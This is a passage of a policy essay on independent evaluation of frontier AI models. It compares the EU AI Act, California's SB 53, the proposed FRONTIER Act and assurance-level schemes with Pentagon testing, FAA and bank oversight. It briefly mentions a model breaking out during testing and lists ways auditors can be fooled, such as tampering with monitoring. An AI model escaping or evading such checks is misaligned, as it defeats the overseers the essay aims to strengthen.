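Article 92 of the Act lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a model without the developer's consent if the developer's documents don't establish whether the model complies, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk. The office can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code. The Commission can then require the developer to improve safeguards or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses risks a fine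 of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had these enforcement powers since August 2, 2026.

However, the Act doesn't make developers wait for approval before releasing a model, and it largely exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. The Commission's powers therefore do little about a model that breaks out during testing or one that a company uses only for its own research.

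The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to test models with systemic risk themselves and to have qualified independent evaluators, chosen by the developer, test them too. They can skip outside evaluation if they searched early and found nobody suitable, or if the new model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process. The Code sets conditions for using the second exception, but the developer makes the initial judgement that the new model is as safe, which is what an outside evaluator would be there to test.

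The Code also contains something close to the safe harbour researchers asked for in 2024. Signatories agree to give suitable outside evaluators free access to released models and not to retaliate against them for responsible testing and publication. Meta declined to sign the Code when it came out in 2025, but the Act still applies to Meta.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. They must disclose how much they used outside evaluators for each new frontier model, but they don't have to use any. The law protects safety staff who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities or to managers, but it doesn't cover what they tell an evaluator such as METR. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 1, 2027.

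An Illinois law passed in July 2026 will require large frontier developers to undergo annual audits from 2028, by competent auditors who are financially independent of them. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) also describes two voluntary schemes. California will officially recognise qualified verifiers, but nobody has to hire one. Connecticut will approve up to five verifiers, and companies that pass can use the result to support their case in civil lawsuits. That gives companies a reason to take part, but also a stronger reason to look for a lenient verifier.

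Neither the UK institute nor CAISI, its American counterpart, can demand access to a model or block its release. By May 2026, Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to let CAISI test models before release. CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by then but lacked permanent legal standing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

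| Arrangement | Who can compel access? | Who chooses the evaluator? | Who controls publication? | Who can stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission | The Commission | The Commission, within confidentiality rules | The Commission, for the EU market |
| EU Code of Practice | Nobody | The developer | Mostly the developer | The developer |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Nobody | The developer | The developer | The developer |
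| UK AI Security Institute and CAISI | Nobody | The developer decides whether to admit them | The two sides agree terms | The developer |
| FRONTIER Act (a bill, not law) | A licensed verifier, with fines for refusal | The developer, from a licensed list | The developer, though officials can challenge redactions | The Secretary of Commerce, if catastrophe is imminent |

### Licensed verifiers

The FRONTIER Act is the most developed American proposal for compulsory outside review. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on July 23, 2026. In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). On December 2, the country still had no comprehensive federal AI law (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). If Congress doesn't pass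 the bill before the current term ends in January, a member will have to reintroduce it.

The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create a new kind of company or nonprofit called an independent verification organisation. To get a licence, a verifier would have to show a new Under Secretary of Commerce that its methods were adequate and that it was independent of the AI industry. Every developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years would have to hire one. The process would then work like this:

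1. The developer gives the verifier access to unredacted records, staff and systems, covering internal use of its models as well as public releases.
2. At least every six months, the verifier sends a report to the government and the developer at the same time. It must describe any limits on its access.
3. The developer has 14 days to tell the verifier how it will fix any weaknesses, and the verifier has another week to judge whether that is enough.
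4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a redacted copy with a description of what it removed and why. The Under Secretary can review redactions that federal or state officials consider too broad.
5. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, with penalties of up to $10 million a day for disobeying, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

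Sending the report to both sides at once would greatly improve on current practice, because a developer could no longer keep a bad result from the government. But developers would still choose and pay their verifiers, as factories in Gujarat did before the experiment there. The bill relies instead on the verifier's fear of losing its licence. The government would have to revoke the licence if models the verifier had approved turned out to lack adequate protections, unless the verifier had recommended adequate fixes and the developer had ignored them.

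Whether that fear would be enough depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose a critical report would make a verifier 20 percentage points more likely to lose a $5 million contract, which is an expected loss of $1 million. If losing its licence would cost the verifier $50 million, leniency would pay when the chance of exposure was below 2%. The chance might well be that low if only a catastrophe would expose the verifier. If the government had a second verifier repeat one assessment in ten, and each repeat had a 50% chance of exposing unjustified leniency, the chance of exposure would be 5% and leniency would cost more than it gained. The bill would let the Under Secretary order such repeats but wouldn't require any.

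The bill would also protect verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless an injured person, or the family of someone who died, could prove wilful misconduct. A small nonprofit might not dare to do the work without some protection, but this much would leave a careless verifier with little to fear from the courts, so repeat checks would matter even more.

The standard the verifier would apply is also a problem. Protection would count as acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. A verifier can assess the risk independently by testing the model, but it would probably get much of its information about future benefits from the company selling the model. A developer that sincerely expected its model to cure diseases could therefore justify a great deal of danger.

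Supporters sometimes describe verification as more hands-on than the bill requires. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a member of Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the idea, called it an independent crash test of the products rather than an audit of whether a lab had kept its commitments. The bill defines an assessment as a review of the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards. A good verifier would test models as part of that review, but whether testing was required would depend on the methods the government approved and on rules nobody has written yet.

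The government would also have few ways to act before a catastrophe was imminent. The bill sets fines for withholding access or reports but not for leaving a weakness unfixed. Later rules could require corrections. Fathom (2026) itself calls for giving the government more ways to make companies close gaps early.

Kalkar and colleagues worry that the whole approach will serve developers' priorities, because it concentrates on catastrophic risks from a few companies and neglects everyday harms from the organisations that use their models. They suggest having an impartial arbiter settle disputes over access and making "insufficient evidence" an official verdict. These changes would help with catastrophic risks as well, since a developer would gain much less by withholding records.

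The first six-monthly reports might not arrive until two years or more after the bill passed. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the rules, and developers would have up to a year to hire a verifier after the first one with spare capacity got its licence. As introduced, the bill would have stopped states from imposing new duties in this area, including audits like the ones in Illinois. On November 19, Trahan released a revised summary, but not the full text, that would let stronger state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

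In October, Senator Maria Cantwell proposed a rival plan that would intervene earlier, by having independent auditors verify federal safeguards before developers release the most dangerous models. Developers would have to give testers and auditors the access they need, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Cantwell is the top Democrat on the Senate committee that handles technology, and her party takes control of both houses in January. But Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, thought it unclear what form new AI legislation would take.

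### Four levels of assurance

"Audited by a third party" can describe three weeks of prompting or years of unrestricted access. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers know which kind of audit was done.

| Level | Length | What auditors can see | What they could catch | What could still fool them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Answers from several versions of one system, plus some internal information | Dangers that appear in standard tests | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; any deliberate concealment |
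| AAL-2: moderate | Months | Versions without safeguards, samples of training logs, incident records, staff interviews | Sloppy safety work; a selective choice of favourable results | Problems in areas they didn't sample; long-running concealment |
| AAL-3: high | Years | All models and their weights, and any decision or system they ask about | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
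| AAL-4: very high | Continuous | Everything, with tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

The levels measure how much confidence an audit justifies, so a company can fail an audit at any level. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier developers and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced ones. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 the highest level in current practice. They thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with large investments. AAL-4 is meant for situations with almost no trust, such as checking whether the United States and China are keeping an agreement on AI safety.

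AAL-1 does little about the errors that a developer's expectations can cause. At that level, auditors largely take the company's account at face value, so they won't learn if the team reran only the surprising results. At AAL-2, auditors reproduce a sample of the company's tests and can see some of the records, so they have a reasonable chance of noticing.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to examine the company as a whole, because an accurate finding about one part can mislead people about the rest. They describe four ways this can happen:

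- An audit may cover the well-behaved public model while staff use a riskier one internally.
- The company may change the software around the model after the audit.
- Components that are each safe may be dangerous together, for example when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat becomes part of an agent with many tools.
- A well-protected public service may sit in front of poorly protected model weights, which a thief could use without any of the safeguards.

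The UK institute ran into the second problem with GPT-5.5, because it could not verify the safeguards that OpenAI finally released.

Kalkar and colleagues would instead attach each finding to one version of a system in one setting. That is more precise, but it works poorly for developers who release models often. If a company releases a model every two months and a thorough audit takes four, the audit will describe an old model by the time it comes out. A review of the company's testing process stays current for longer, though it provides less information about any particular model. An ongoing company review plus quick tests of each release would probably work better than either alone.

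Cost shouldn't be the main obstacle, since skilled auditors and secure ways to show them trade secrets are much scarcer than money. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. A developer just meeting the FRONTIER Act's spending threshold would spend about $3.3 billion a year on AI development, so a $5 million audit would add about 0.15%.

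The levels also show a mismatch in the FRONTIER Act. Its verifiers would get broad, continuing access of the kind that belongs near AAL-3, but at that level Brundage and colleagues require that the auditor's pay not come from the company. They also want an official body to audit the auditors, like the one overseeing the accounting firms of American public companies since the Enron scandal.

### The Pentagon's test office

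In the early 1980s, members of Congress suspected that the armed services were too lenient when testing weapons they wanted to buy. The services had often promoted a weapon for years before testing it, so they expected it to pass, and careers depended on the result. In 1983 Congress created a Director of Operational Test and Evaluation inside the Pentagon. The services still run most of the tests, but the director approves the plans, observes the tests and reports separately to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress. By law, a major weapon can't go into full production until it has finished realistic tests and the director has reported on them. The manufacturer's staff can take part in these tests only in the roles they would have in combat, such as maintenance.

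The arrangement deals with capture by having the director report to Congress as well as to the defence secretary, who can't withhold a finding he or she dislikes. In 1985, for example, the Pentagon cancelled the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun after realistic tests went badly, even though it had already spent about $1.8 billion. The office also shows that an independent evaluator doesn't need to run every test. It can use the military services' expertise and still control the plan and the verdict, which may be a practical model for AI, where few outsiders can run the tests themselves.

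The office has been easier to weaken than to overrule. The Pentagon left the director's post empty until 1985. The rules for limited production also let the F-35's manufacturer deliver nearly 1,000 planes before the fighter was approved for full production in March 2024. An AI developer could do something similar by calling a release to millions of people a "preview". In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office's staff to 46, about half its former size. Congress had guaranteed the director's right to report, but that right is worth less if too few staff remain to do the work.

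Critics have long complained that the tests delay weapons. The office has answered that most delays come from fixing the defects, which somebody would have to do anyway. It has an interest in saying so, but the distinction between time spent testing and time spent fixing defects matters for AI too. If a test finds a serious flaw, a fair comparison is between the time it takes to fix the flaw before release and the time it would take afterward.

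### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it lets manufacturers' employees certify much of the work on its behalf. For the 737 MAX, the FAA eventually delegated 79 of 91 certification plans to Boeing, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. Boeing selected the employees who did this work, paid them and decided their promotions.

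The plane had software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. Partway through the project, Boeing made MCAS much more powerful, but key FAA staff didn't understand the change. The system could also act on a single faulty sensor. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

The FAA relied on the delegated employees because they had the expertise, but in an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39% of those who responded said they had felt undue pressure. As the FAA delegated more, it also lost detailed knowledge of the plane and became less able to tell which decisions to take back. A government that left AI testing to developers' own safety teams and only checked their paperwork could end up in the same position within a few model generations.

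The FAA had let Boeing employees do some of its certification work on the 737 MAX, which saved both organizations time. The United States then grounded the plane for 20 months. In 2020 Congress required the FAA to individually approve the manufacturers' employees who act for it, and banned manufacturers from interfering with their work. The reform reduces the pressure on these employees but doesn't remove its source, since Boeing still employs them.

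### Examiners inside banks

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to bank examiners, who have far more power than any AI evaluator but have still missed large problems.

In 2012 traders at JPMorgan's London office lost about $6.2 billion on complicated bets. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the bank's main regulator, had about 65 examiners working inside the bank. A Senate investigation the next year found that the bank had left important information out of its reports and that the regulator had overlooked warning signs in the reports it did receive. Examiners who work inside a company still depend on it to tell them where to look, so the number of examiners is a poor measure of how effective an embedded programme is.

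Working so closely with a bank can also make examiners reluctant to challenge it. In 2009, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York commissioned a review of its own supervision. The review, led by the finance professor David Beim, found that supervisors were too deferential to banks. Regulators can limit this by rotating examiners between banks, but they then lose some of what the examiners have learned. Rotating AI evaluators would lose more, because developers' internal systems are probably less alike than banks' accounts.

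Even when examiners find the problems, their agency may be slow to act. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from Federal Reserve supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The Fed later concluded that it had not pushed the bank hard enough to fix the problems. The FRONTIER Act could fail in the same way if a verifier reported problems accurately but the Secretary of Commerce kept waiting for the developer to fix them.

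### Governments have stakes too

A government tester doesn't need a developer's fees, but its government may badly want the developer to succeed. Some of the best evidence that this kind of interest affects verdicts comes from bank supervision. Federal and state regulators took turns examining the same state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule, which let the economist Sumit Agarwal and colleagues compare their grades in a 2014 paper. Federal examiners downgraded banks about twice as often as state examiners did. This seemed to be because state regulators gave more weight to the local economy, and partly because the regulators' resources differed. The researchers found no sign that examiners' hopes of getting jobs at the banks explained the gap, though this is a common worry about AI evaluators too.

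The Commerce Department would face the same temptation on a national scale. It houses CAISI, and promoting American industry is one of its main jobs. Under the FRONTIER Act, its Secretary would make the final decision on emergency orders and appoint the Under Secretary who licenses the verifiers. Unlike the Pentagon's test director, the Under Secretary would not need the Senate's approval. The bill lets developers challenge an emergency order in court, but it gives nobody a comparable way to challenge a decision not to issue one.

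Governments also buy the models they test. In March 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons, Tom's Hardware reports. Two months later CAISI renegotiated its agreement to test Anthropic's models. There is no evidence that the dispute affected those tests, but a government in a dispute with a developer could have a reason to be too harsh on it or too easy on its rivals. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful federal government activity, so verifiers would not have to assess dangers from the government's own lawful use of a model, where the government's judgement is most likely to be biased.

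Government testers also hire people who used to work for developers. Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, gave up his Anthropic equity to run CAISI. The administration pushed him out after four days, reportedly because White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic. Outsiders can't easily tell whether his removal made CAISI more or less independent. The concern about his ties was reasonable, but he had already given up his financial stake, and the White House was in the middle of a dispute with Anthropic. A director with a fixed term, whom a president could remove only for a stated cause, would be harder to replace for political reasons.

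Governments could check each other, since Britain has little reason to protect an American company's launch and neither government controls the other's testers. Government AI institutes have already run three joint testing exercises. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. In a 2025 exercise led by Singapore and Britain, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing, translated test data into Kiswahili and helped with the analysis, but there is no record of it running a model. An institute in that position can improve a test, but it can't repeat the test to check the first result. It would need its own computing power and its own access to the model, and access to an unreleased model would still usually depend on the developer.
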